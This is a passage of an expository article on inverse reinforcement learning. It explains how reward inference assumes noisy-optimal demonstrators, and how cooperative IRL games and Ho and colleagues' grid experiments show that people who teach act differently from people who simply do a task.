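# Inverse reinforcement learning and demonstrators who act to inform

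## How inverse reinforcement learning reads behaviour, and what it assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour. An algorithm takes a record of behaviour, such as a driver's routes through a city, and returns a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is for that person. Engineers use the reward function to build machines that pursue the same goals in new environments. The inference always depends on a model of how people's goals lead to their actions, and the usual model assumes that the person is carrying out a task without thinking about who might be watching.

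People often do think about what an observer will learn from their actions. A parent tying her own shoes before work does it fast and without looking. When she shows her child how to tie them, she slows down, exaggerates the loops, pauses, and repeats the step that matters. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) uses this contrast to introduce its theory of demonstration. The knot is the same both times, but an observer who mistakes the demonstration for ordinary tying may draw odd conclusions, for instance that a good knot takes a long time.

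### States, actions and the inverse problem

Researchers describe a task, such as a woman's walk to work, as a Markov decision process. The *state* is the corner where she stands, and her *actions* are the streets she can take from there. A transition rule gives the corner each street leads to. Her reward function might subtract a point for every minute and add a little for shade, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A *policy* is her rule for choosing a street at each corner, possibly with some randomness. The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on. A street with little shade can therefore have a high Q if it leads to a shady park.

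Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a good policy. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem, which is to determine the reward function an actor is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time, as quoted in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), Ng and Russell wanted to use it to model how animals and people learn, and to supply machines with reward functions that nobody knows how to write down, such as the one for scrambling an egg.

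Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every walk to work optimal. Rawat and Rust describe a less trivial family, which adds to each street's reward a suitably discounted bonus for the corner it leads to and subtracts the bonus for the corner it leaves. The walker's preferences among routes do not change, so watching her on these streets cannot reveal whether the bonuses are there. But if the city reroutes the streets and the bonuses stay attached to them, the reward functions with and without bonuses can predict different walks. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by selecting the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats its alternatives by a clear margin.

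### A noisy chooser and a literal observer

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on a single answer and kept a probability for every candidate reward function. For that they needed to know how likely each action is under each candidate. They assumed that people usually choose the better action and slip more often when the difference is small:

P(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a) / T) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / T)

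The sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s, and R is the reward function used to compute Q. T is the *temperature*, which sets how noisy the choices are. When T is near zero, the person nearly always takes the best action, and when T is very high, she chooses almost at random. Papers call this rule softmax choice, Boltzmann rationality or noisy optimality. Many of them use the inverse of T, written α or β, so a higher value means less noisy choices.

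The observer starts with a prior belief P(R) over reward functions and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) uses the same pair of formulas to describe a *literal observer*, a person or program that assumes the demonstrator is only doing the task.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Someone can go left or right, and the observer is considering two reward functions. Under reward A, left has a Q of 1 and right has a Q of 0; under reward B the values are the other way round. The temperature is 1 and the observer begins at 0.50 for each. The chance of going left is e/(e + 1), or 0.73, under A and 0.27 under B. The person goes left, and the observer's belief in A becomes

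(0.50 × 0.73) / (0.50 × 0.73 + 0.50 × 0.27) = 0.73.

A second left would raise the belief to 0.88, while a right would return it to 0.50. The temperature determines how much each choice shifts the belief. At a temperature of 2, the first left would have moved it only to 0.62.

If we add a third action, going straight on, with a Q of 3 under both rewards, the person takes it about 84 times in 100 whichever reward is true. The two probabilities are equal, so they cancel in Bayes' rule, and an observer who sees her go straight on still gives each reward a probability of 0.50, however many times she does it. So a person can do a task very well and, for that reason, show an observer almost nothing about which of two things she wants.

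Ramachandran and Amir state two assumptions that allow them to multiply the probabilities together. The first is that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and not, for example, experimenting to see what happens. The second is that the expert's policy is stationary, which means that it does not change with time or with what happened at earlier steps. Their tests relaxed these conditions slightly, using simulated demonstrators that were either learners stopped short of the best policy or planners that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered the true rewards substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm, so it evidently tolerates some incompetence. But neither kind of demonstrator was trying to teach. A teacher would strain both conditions, because she gives up reward to make a point and stops doing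 so once the learner has understood.

### Why researchers model people this way

Rawat and Rust find that the softmax formula is still prevalent in IRL, and they show that it matches a choice formula economists have long used to estimate preferences. Economists usually attribute the randomness in choices to things that the person can see and the analyst cannot, whereas Ramachandran and Amir treat it as error. A third derivation, maximum causal entropy, selects the most random policy that still matches the demonstrator's averages, such as the typical distance and number of turns in a driver's trips. This also gives a softmax rule, with a slightly different Q that allows for noise in later choices.

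Newer methods use neural networks to represent the reward, or train one network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The computation has changed a great deal, but the methods still make much the same assumptions about the demonstrator. Rawat and Rust still describe a person who maximises expected reward, and they report relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, name optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation as the most common models of behaviour in the field, and add that human behaviour is much more complex than any of them.

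Researchers keep a model that everyone agrees is too simple partly because an observer needs some model of how people choose in order to interpret their behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot, in general, infer both a person's reward function and her way of choosing from her behaviour. The person who went left may want what reward A describes and be good at getting it, or she may want what reward B describes and reliably pick the worse action. Her choices look the same in both cases. If the observer assumes that she is competent, each action has a definite meaning, roughly as a word has a dictionary meaning before anyone asks what a speaker was hinting at.

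The assumption also keeps the computation feasible. A literal observer solves one planning problem to evaluate each candidate reward function, and even that can take a lot of computation. According to Rawat and Rust, the work in each pass of the simplest method scales with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. If the demonstrator also tracks what the observer believes, her planning problem needs a separate state for every combination of corner and belief. With just two candidate rewards, and belief recorded in steps of 0.01, the number of states grows 101-fold and the work per pass about 10,000-fold. Both grow far more when there are more candidates.

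The assumption is plausible for many people. A taxi driver heading for the airport is not trying to inform a learning algorithm. Ziebart and colleagues developed *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for driving and navigation data, which they describe as noisy and imperfect. According to Rawat and Rust, the approach correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing when applied to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They also describe what they believe to be the largest published use of IRL, in which a team fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Some drivers in these data were surely lost or distracted, but hardly any can have taken a detour to teach Google something.

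The assumption that people are rational apart from some randomness has a more general attraction, which Ho and Griffiths (2021) bring out in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*. It yields a prediction in any setting, though they say outright that it is false as a description of people. An engineer wants a model of people that is accurate and also applies to situations nobody has studied. Psychologists have listed many specific ways in which people depart from rational choice, but it is hard to know which of them will dominate in a new setting.

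Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named the standard assumption *demonstration by expert*, in which the demonstrator acts optimally for the task, as if no learner were there. They treat the noisy rule as a variation on this assumption and prove that such a demonstration is not always the best one for a robot that will later act on what it has learned.

### Planning for the world and planning for a mind

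The parent with the shoelaces wants the shoes tied and wants the child to learn how. Ho and colleagues, in *Communication in Action*, build their account on the difference between *instrumental planning*, in which a person chooses actions only for their effects on the world, and *belief-directed planning*, in which she also chooses them for their effects on what an observer believes. When choosing a street, for example, an instrumental planner considers only where each one leads, while a belief-directed planner also considers what an observer would conclude from her choice.

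The second kind of planning depends on the first. To predict what the child will conclude from an exaggerated loop, the parent needs to know roughly how the child interprets actions. Ho and colleagues suppose that she starts by imagining a literal observer, who treats every action he sees as an attempt to get the task done. A speaker can use a word's conventional meaning to hint at something else. Actions have no such conventional meaning, so on their account the parent uses an action's ordinary purpose instead.

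In the three-way choice from earlier, suppose that reward A is the true one. An instrumental planner goes straight on, collects 3, and leaves the observer's probability for A at 0.50. A belief-directed planner may go left. She collects only 1, but left is e times as likely under A as under B, so the literal observer's probability for A rises to 0.73. Her choice depends on whether she values being understood enough to give up two points.

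### What the noise term leaves out

The temperature does not fully solve this problem, even though it allows for departures from the best action, such as going left. It does help a good deal when the departures are mistakes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a mathematical study of how far behaviour can stray from the assumed model before the inferred reward goes wrong, shows that strict optimality tolerates no mismatch, while the Boltzmann rule tolerates many kinds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that an observer who has the temperature wrong can still recover the right ranking of policies.

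But *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes Boltzmann rationality as a model of a person's inability to optimise the true reward. The parent who ties a slow, exaggerated bow can also tie a fast one. In the three-way example, the rule gives left a probability of about 0.11 under reward A. Raising the temperature brings the probability of each action closer to one third, but left never becomes more likely than straight on, because the rule always ranks actions by their Q values. It therefore cannot model a person who goes left every time in order to be understood. If the observer can revise the Q values, he will decide that she prefers left for its own sake, and he will become surer when she does it again. *Supervised Reward Inference* states the general condition that, even with unlimited data, assuming Boltzmann rationality identifies the right policies only if the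 person takes the best actions most often.

The Boltzmann rule also treats each slip as independent of the last. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a commuter who takes route A four days running although route B is shorter. With her reward function known and fixed, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B with high confidence on the fifth day. They propose a model in which the commuter settles on a whole policy, with better policies more probable, so that the observer can learn her habits. This model captures consistency but not teaching, because the probability of a policy still depends only on the reward it earns, not on what it reveals to an observer. The distinction matters for real people, since Ho and colleagues found that extra randomness did not account for how their participants behaved when asked to show a task.

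A remedy designed for error can make matters worse when a demonstrator is acting to inform. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) study the training of language models from human preferences, where the same choice rule is standard and its noise setting is usually a constant. They argue that using a constant amounts to assuming uniform random noise, when people's errors are often systematic. So they have a language model estimate how likely each judgement is to reflect a cognitive bias, and give suspect judgements less weight. This is sensible for biased judgements, and their trained models became less likely to prefer biased answers. A detour taken to inform someone is also systematic, but it is the part of the demonstration that the person most wanted the learner to notice, so an observer who discounted it as unreliable would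 lose the information it was meant to convey.

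## The paperclips-and-staples game: why an expert's demonstration is not the best lesson

A person who takes a detour to inform an observer gives up some reward now and can recover it only through what the observer does later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the observer a second player. In their game, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. They called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and later papers usually call it an *assistance game*. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) that the original version was the simplest case of a wider class.

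Adding the second player also fixes a problem with how IRL is usually used. A robot that watched someone's mornings and adopted her reward function would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the robot always tries to maximize her reward, so after watching one morning it can have her coffee ready while she washes.

### A game with one secret

The game is a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot. The next state and the reward both depend on the two players' actions. The reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), also depends on a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ. Both players know the probabilities for this draw, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The best pair of policies has the highest expected sum of discounted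 rewards.

The reward has no separate term for teaching. The human teaches whenever a better-informed robot will bring her more reward than she gives up by teaching, and the robot learns for the same reason. In research on optimal teaching, by contrast, the learner's progress is the goal itself. The game also differs from the economist's problem of an employer and an employee, because the employee has desires of her own, while the human and the robot share a reward and differ only in what they know.

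### Why the robot only needs to remember a belief

Each player could in principle use the entire history so far, which grows with every step. When partners each make private observations, they may also have to track beliefs about each other's beliefs, and the time needed to find the best joint plan can grow doubly exponentially. An assistance game avoids this because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not.

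Theorem 1 reduces the game to a planning problem for a single coordinator that sees only what both players see. The coordinator does not know θ, so it gives the human a rule of the form "if θ is this, do that" and gives the robot an action. It can reproduce any pair of policies, and the two players can carry out any plan it makes. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ.

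In any POMDP, a probability for each hidden state is as useful for choosing actions as the full history. Here the world state is visible, so the robot is uncertain only about θ. By the corollary to Theorem 1, some optimal pair of policies has the robot act only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human act only on those two things and θ itself. She can work out the robot's belief because she has seen everything it has seen. This gives belief-directed planning a formal basis, because a human who plans over states and the robot's beliefs can do as well as one who uses the full history.

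The coordinator's problem can still be hard, because at every step the coordinator has to choose a whole rule that assigns the human an action for each value of θ. If she has three actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to consider. Later algorithms avoid much of this work. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) also point out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done had θ been different.

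### Two staples or one of each

To study demonstrations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide the game into a learning phase, in which the human acts and the robot learns (in general, the robot may also act), and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. The demonstration-by-expert assumption then means that the human follows a specific policy, π^E, under which she takes the action with the highest immediate reward on each of her turns.

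In the paperclips-and-staples game, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human values p paperclips and q staples at θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is the weight she puts on paperclips and lies between 0 and 1. She acts first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. At the start, it considers every value of θ equally likely.

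In the deployment phase, the robot will learn nothing more, so by Theorem 2 it should act as if θ were the mean of its belief. Suppose the human follows π^E, making two staples when θ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above, and one of each at exactly 0.5. If she makes two staples, the robot's belief is spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5, against 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes 90 staples. Likewise, if she makes two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If she makes one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, while 90 of either item would be worth 45. IRL is this procedure of inferring θ as if from an expert and then acting on the mean, so it is the robot's best response to an expert.

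A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. The table gives the total reward from each of her choices, including the reward from the robot's reply.

| She makes | The robot makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

If the human acts as an expert and makes two staples, her items are worth 1.02 and the robot's output is worth 45.9. If she makes one paperclip and one staple instead, her items are worth 1, a loss of 0.02, but the robot's output is worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

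Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), so θ must be above 41/92, or about 0.446. It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, so θ must be below 51/92, or about 0.554. The human who takes the robot into account therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between these two values, while the expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

She does not send the mixed signal every time it would improve the robot's output. At θ = 0.445, the robot would do better by 0.05 if it made 50 of each, but she would lose 0.11 by sending the signal. Once she adopts the new policy, the robot's replies are still the best ones, so neither player can gain by changing alone.

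### How much the theorem establishes

The example proves Theorem 3, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E, where br stands for "best response" and π^E is expert behavior. In some games, if a robot responds as well as possible to a human who behaves as an expert, her best response to that robot is to stop behaving as an expert. The robot's method assumes expert behavior, but using that method gives her a reason to behave differently.

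The theorem is only a claim that such games exist. If the robot could not make the mixed batch, the human could do no better than π^E, because her one useful message would be which item she prefers, and the expert's choice already conveys that. Even in the original game, most humans gain nothing. The benefit is concentrated in the roughly 11% of θ values between 41/92 and 51/92. A human with θ near 0.5 gains almost five points, but averaged over all values of θ, the total reward rises only from 69.0 to about 69.3.

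The theorem also doesn't establish anything about how people behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues go further in a remark, saying we should expect experienced users of such systems to give demonstrations designed for fast learning. This prediction about people depends on users understanding roughly how the robot learns and caring about what it will do afterwards.

### Instructive demonstrations on a grid

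With three choices each, the best lesson can be found by trying every policy. For larger problems Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a shortcut that works when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to certain places on a map. A robot that applies IRL to such a reward will try to reproduce the total amount of each feature that it saw in the demonstration. So the human first calculates the feature totals φ_θ that the robot would expect from someone with her true weights θ. She then chooses the path τ that maximises

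φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward she collects along the path. The second is a penalty for the mismatch between the path's feature totals φ(τ) and the totals she wants the robot to see, and η sets how much reward she will give up to reduce that mismatch. Ideally the penalty would measure how much reward the robot later loses through its mistaken inference, but calculating that takes a lot of computation, so the formula uses the squared distance instead.

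They tested the rule in a navigation game. The human starts in the middle of a grid and steers for the first half of the game while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random square and steers alone. The reward has either 3 or 10 features, each strongest at one point and fading with distance. The robot infers the reward with maximum-entropy IRL. They drew 500 random sets of weights for each number of features, and for each set they gave the robot an expert demonstration and an instructive one.

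In the example map, the expert goes straight to the most rewarding spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The instructive path visits both areas of high reward, and the robot's inferred map comes much closer to the true one. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. Hadfield-Menell (2021) gives the averages in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, the thesis that collects this work. With 3 features, regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after instructive ones. With 10 features, it was 16.1 and 4.3.

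In the harder condition, regret fell by almost three quarters, but the robot's estimate of the reward improved much less. Its distance from the true reward fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. Apparently a single path can teach a robot to act well without teaching it everything the human values.

A follow-up varied how optimal the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at a moderate setting. A robot that assumes a very high temperature treats her path as random and learns nothing from it. A robot that assumes a temperature near zero expects many different rewards to produce exactly the same best path, so she cannot show it which one is hers. At a moderate temperature, the robot can use small differences between paths as evidence. The best temperature for learning from a teacher may therefore differ from the one that most accurately describes her errors.

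All the humans in these tests were simulated. They knew the true weights and the robot's algorithm, computed their paths from the formula, and used a value of η tuned in advance. The expert was limited to one demonstration from a fixed starting point. Several expert paths from different corners of the map would probably have narrowed the gap. The large differences in regret are best read as showing what an ideal teacher could achieve with a robot that does not know it is being taught.

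### Who decides what the signal means

That robot interprets every path as an expert's, so the simulated human knows exactly how it will interpret hers. The best pair of policies in a game also requires the robot to know how she has chosen to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find this pair in Theorem 1 by letting one coordinator program both players before the human learns θ. They call this clearly infeasible in reality and leave to future work how two independent players could arrive at matching policies.

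The players in the staples game could reverse the code, so that two paperclips mean "I want staples" and two staples mean "I want paperclips". A human who wants only staples would then make two paperclips she doesn't want, but the robot would make her 90 staples. If she alone went back to the natural code, it would make her 90 paperclips. The robot has no reason to change either, so the reversed code is stable. Its average reward is about 68.3, only a point less than the natural code's. But if the human uses the natural code and the robot uses the reversed one, the average falls to about 24.8. If the robot instead ignored her and always made 50 of each, the average would be 51.5.

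Research on human-machine teamwork calls such stable codes conventions. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a set of policies that work together almost as well as each does with a copy of itself, but do worse by at least a fixed amount with policies from other conventions. Two conventions can score equally well on their own and still fail when mixed. *NestRL* (2026) concludes that computing one good equilibrium is not enough for a robot whose human partner may follow another. It adds that people adjust to the robot while it adjusts to them.

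A stable pair can also perform poorly. Hadfield-Menell proves this with an example in which a human either likes lava or dislikes it just as strongly. On the training map, several routes are equally good whether she likes lava or not. If she picks among them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and later has to guess whether to enter a world that contains it. Neither player can fix this alone, because a meaningful choice of route is useless if the robot ignores it, and a random choice gives the robot no information. If they agree that one route means "likes lava" and another means "dislikes it", the robot always chooses correctly. The opposite assignment works equally well, but a robot that expects the wrong assignment will always choose incorrectly.

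Hadfield-Menell told Filan that equilibrium analysis of these games should be used "carefully", and described a tension between informativeness and robustness. In a maze where moves carry no penalty, a human could ignore the maze and spell out her reward in binary with left and right turns. Her moves could convey almost unlimited information, but there are countless ways to write a reward in binary, and a robot that assumed the wrong one could do arbitrarily badly. Imitation conveys less information but relies only on the assumption that people do roughly what they want.

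The staples game lies between these extremes. The human's own two items are worth something to her, so the natural code is slightly better than the reversed one, and both players have a reason to expect it. They can also reach the natural code by reasoning step by step from the task-only expert. The robot chooses its best response to that expert, and the human then chooses her best response to that robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning reaches an optimal pair in a special class of assistance games. This reasoning still requires both players to start from the same model of an expert.

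Players who meet repeatedly may be able to learn a code instead. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of many one-step rounds in which the human's preference can change from round to round. The human's algorithm works out good policies for both players, plays her half, and rarely changes these policies. The assistant does not know the policies, but it sees the reward after each round and learns which reply to each of her actions earns the most. Seeing the reward lets it discover a code that nobody has explained to it. The robot in the staples game has no such feedback before it acts.

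Over many rounds, the two players are guaranteed close to at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction. Ignoring constants and logarithms, cutting the per-round shortfall from this 63% to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. It takes only 100 times as many if the players agree beforehand on a codebook that lets the human announce a change of policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players without a codebook can learn as fast, and how to extend the method to long interactions under one fixed preference, as when someone teaches a robot a task. The guarantee applies only if the human follows their algorithm.

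## The coloured-tile experiment: how people act when they show a task instead of doing it

The teachers in the grid tests of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were programs that knew the robot's algorithm. People who show someone a task have no formula to follow, and they might not change their behaviour in any useful way. Ho and colleagues tested this in *Showing versus Doing*, which they presented at a machine learning conference in 2016 and posted to a preprint server in October 2026. They asked some people to do a task and others to show it, and compared both groups with a model of teaching borrowed from psychology.

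### Choosing examples for a learner

The model comes from *Bayesian pedagogy*, a theory in which a teacher chooses examples according to what a learner would infer from them. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) developed it for simple concepts. Ho and colleagues give the example of a teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" and compares two sets of examples that fit the concept, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. If three even numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 1,000, with replacement, each sequence has a 1 in 125 million chance of coming up. But under the rival concept "the number 2", {2, 2, 2} is the only possible sequence. A learner who assumes the examples are random draws and considers only these two concepts will therefore be almost certain of "the number 2" after seeing {2, 2, 2} and certain of "even numbers" after seeing {2, 18, 202}.

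A good teacher picks the second set because it rules out the rival. The theory expresses this as a rule for choosing data d to teach a hypothesis h:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. At 0 she picks at random. At 1 she picks each example in proportion to how strongly it would make the learner believe the right answer, and at very high values she nearly always picks the best one. Shafto and colleagues prefer lower values because a teacher rarely knows exactly what her learner assumes.

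Shafto and colleagues tested the rule by asking 18 students to teach the position of a rectangle by marking two points on a board, each of which the computer labelled as inside or outside. After adjustment for area, 87% of the points inside the rectangle were at the corners, and 97% of those outside were close to the edge. In the full theory, the learner also knows that he is being taught, and teacher and learner reason about each other until neither would change strategy. Ho and colleagues stop this reasoning much earlier, with a teacher who addresses a literal observer.

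### From examples to paths

To apply the rule to demonstrations, Ho and colleagues treat a whole path through a grid as one example and the reward function as the concept. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each candidate reward function, work out how someone doing the task would act, using the softmax rule.
2. List the possible paths up to a maximum length, leaving out any that would be very improbable under every candidate.
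3. Multiply the action probabilities along each path to get its probability under each candidate.
4. Use Bayes' rule to find what a literal observer would believe after seeing each complete path, if he began with equal belief in every candidate.
5. Choose among the paths with probability proportional to the observer's belief in the true reward function, raised to the power α.

Ho and colleagues work through a case with two goals. An example is a grid three squares wide and two high, where a person starts in the middle of the bottom row, with goal X in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right. She can reach either goal in two moves, through the middle of the grid or along the outside. In the table, the error rates for the person doing the task are invented, and the other figures are computed from them. The last two columns assume that X is the true goal.

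| Path | Doing, goal is X | Doing, goal is Y | Observer's belief in X | Showing X, α = 1 | Showing X, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up to X | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Up, then left to X | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Up, then right to Y | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Right, then up to Y | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Someone doing the task has no reason to prefer either route to X, but someone showing it prefers to go left first, because a person heading for Y would seldom start that way. Ho and colleagues prove that the demonstrator always has this preference in their grid if the person doing the task follows a softmax rule. Its strength depends on α and is slight at α = 1. At that setting the demonstrator also ends up at the wrong goal one time in ten, because the last step of the calculation includes no reward for reaching the right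 one.

### Experiment 1: three possible goals

The first experiment used a larger grid with three goals. To reach the one at the upper right, a person could go right and then up, or up and then right. Someone heading for the goal at the lower right would also move right, so the model predicts that a person showing the way will go up first. It also predicts loops when extra steps carry almost no penalty, because she can return to a square where one move is especially informative and repeat it.

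Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed data from 59. Everyone first practised finding a hidden reward. In the Do condition, participants were then told where the reward was and earned a bonus for reaching it. In the Show condition, they were asked to show a partner where the reward was, and their bonus depended on how well a randomly matched partner did after seeing their responses. Each person completed nine trials, three for each goal.

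For two of the goals, one way of entering the goal square distinguished it from the others. People in the Show condition entered that way on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 in the Do condition. Instructions to show therefore raised the rate from about a third of trials to about three fifths, but people still took an ambiguous route on the other two fifths. This behaviour is closer to that of a teacher with a moderate α than to that of one who always picks the best path. People in the Show condition used the distinguishing route more often even though arriving at a goal already reveals its location.

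For the third goal, at the lower right, the model predicts no difference between the conditions, but people in the Show condition changed direction more than once on 0.83 of the three trials, against 0.26 in the Do condition. Ho and colleagues suggest that a zigzag was the closest these people could get to a diagonal line, and so a way to show that they were heading straight for the goal.

The swerves also show a weakness in the model of doing. A reviewer of Ho and colleagues' draft pointed out that a noisy planner should swerve often. If a goal is two squares across and two squares up, four of the six shortest routes change direction more than once, and the softmax rule does not penalise the extra turns. Yet people in the Do condition swerved on fewer than one trial in ten. They seem to prefer routes with a single turn, and an observer who knew this would find a zigzag more surprising, and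 perhaps more meaningful, than the model's literal observer does.

### Experiment 2: coloured tiles

Showing a learner where one goal is teaches him little he can use elsewhere. Ho and colleagues explain in *Communication in Action* that if the learner will only ever face the same grid, the best demonstration is to do the task well and let him copy it. When he needs to learn something general, the best way to show the task differs from the best way to do it. The second experiment therefore used rewards that depend on colour, so that a learner could apply what he learned to a new grid.

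The person moved a blue circle from a fixed start to a yellow goal. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, independently of the other colours, which gives eight possible reward functions. The person lost 2 points for each step on a dangerous tile and nothing for a step on a safe one. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, 5 for the tile and 5 for completing the round. Each point was worth 2 cents on top of a base payment of one dollar.

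Sixty people took part, and data from 58 were complete, 29 in each condition. In a training phase, they learned each of the eight reward functions by trial and error and applied it to a different grid. They then played eight test rounds without feedback. Everyone knew which colours were safe in each round and won or lost points for their own moves. People in the Show condition also expected a partner to watch their moves without seeing the points, then use what he learned on a separate grid, with his winnings added to theirs. Ho and colleagues in fact paid each demonstrator as though the partner had done as well as possible, so a poor demonstration cost nobody money.

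People in the Do condition took efficient routes to the goal, while those in the Show condition wandered. They passed through several safe colours on one trip, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and stepped back and forth across the boundary between two safe colours. Ho and colleagues measured these behaviours in three ways, and the difference between the two conditions was statistically significant on each measure.

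| Measure | Show | Do |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Share of coloured tiles among visits, after the first coloured one | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Returns to a square already visited | 1.38 | 0.10 |

Entropy is zero when a path touches only one colour and highest when it visits all three equally often. The first two differences are modest, but the third is large because people who were only doing the task almost never retraced their steps.

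Going back and forth makes sense when the audience is a literal observer, even though it looks odd. Suppose he sees someone choose between a white tile and an orange one that lead equally well to the goal, and he assumes a temperature of 1. He expects her to step on orange half the time if it is safe and about 12% of the time if it is dangerous. If he starts out undecided, one step onto orange raises his belief that it is safe to 0.81, and a second raises it to 0.95, because he counts each step as fresh evidence. If she chooses white instead, his belief that orange is dangerous rises only to 0.64. Stepping on a tile is therefore stronger evidence than avoiding it, and stepping on it repeatedly is stronger still. A person whose shortest route crosses only one of two safe colours has good reason to detour onto the other.

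Ho and colleagues tested whether the Show group was simply behaving more randomly by fitting the ordinary planner and the teaching model to each combination of condition and reward function. The ordinary planner described the Do group better, and the teaching model described the Show group better. The planner's temperature parameter allowed for random behaviour, and for half the reward functions its best-fitting value was higher in the Show condition than in the Do condition, but the planner still fitted the Show group worse than the teaching model did. In the teaching model, the best α for the Show group was 1 for five of the reward functions and between 5 and 20 for the other three, so there is no clear evidence of one fixed degree of effort in teaching.

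### What the detours cost

The two groups won about the same number of points. A reviewer correctly objected to the draft's description of the longer paths as potentially suboptimal. Extra steps didn't lose points, so a longer path across safe tiles earned exactly as much as a direct route. In the staples game, the human gave up a little reward to send her signal. The people in this experiment gave up some time and hardly any money, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how much people would sacrifice to teach.

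Judged by points alone, the Show group were as good as experts. But they broke the standard assumption by choosing among equally rewarding paths according to what a partner could learn from each, which the softmax rule does not allow for. Their loops also broke the assumption of a stationary policy, because a person who crosses a boundary three times and then walks on acts differently on different visits to the same square.

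### Training a standard algorithm on both kinds of path

Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to an IRL algorithm that had no model of teaching. They used maximum-likelihood IRL, which *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) introduced. It assumes that the expert is nearly optimal but slightly noisy. The algorithm starts with random reward weights for features such as tile colours. It then repeatedly calculates how probable the observed path would be under the current weights and adjusts them to make the path more probable.

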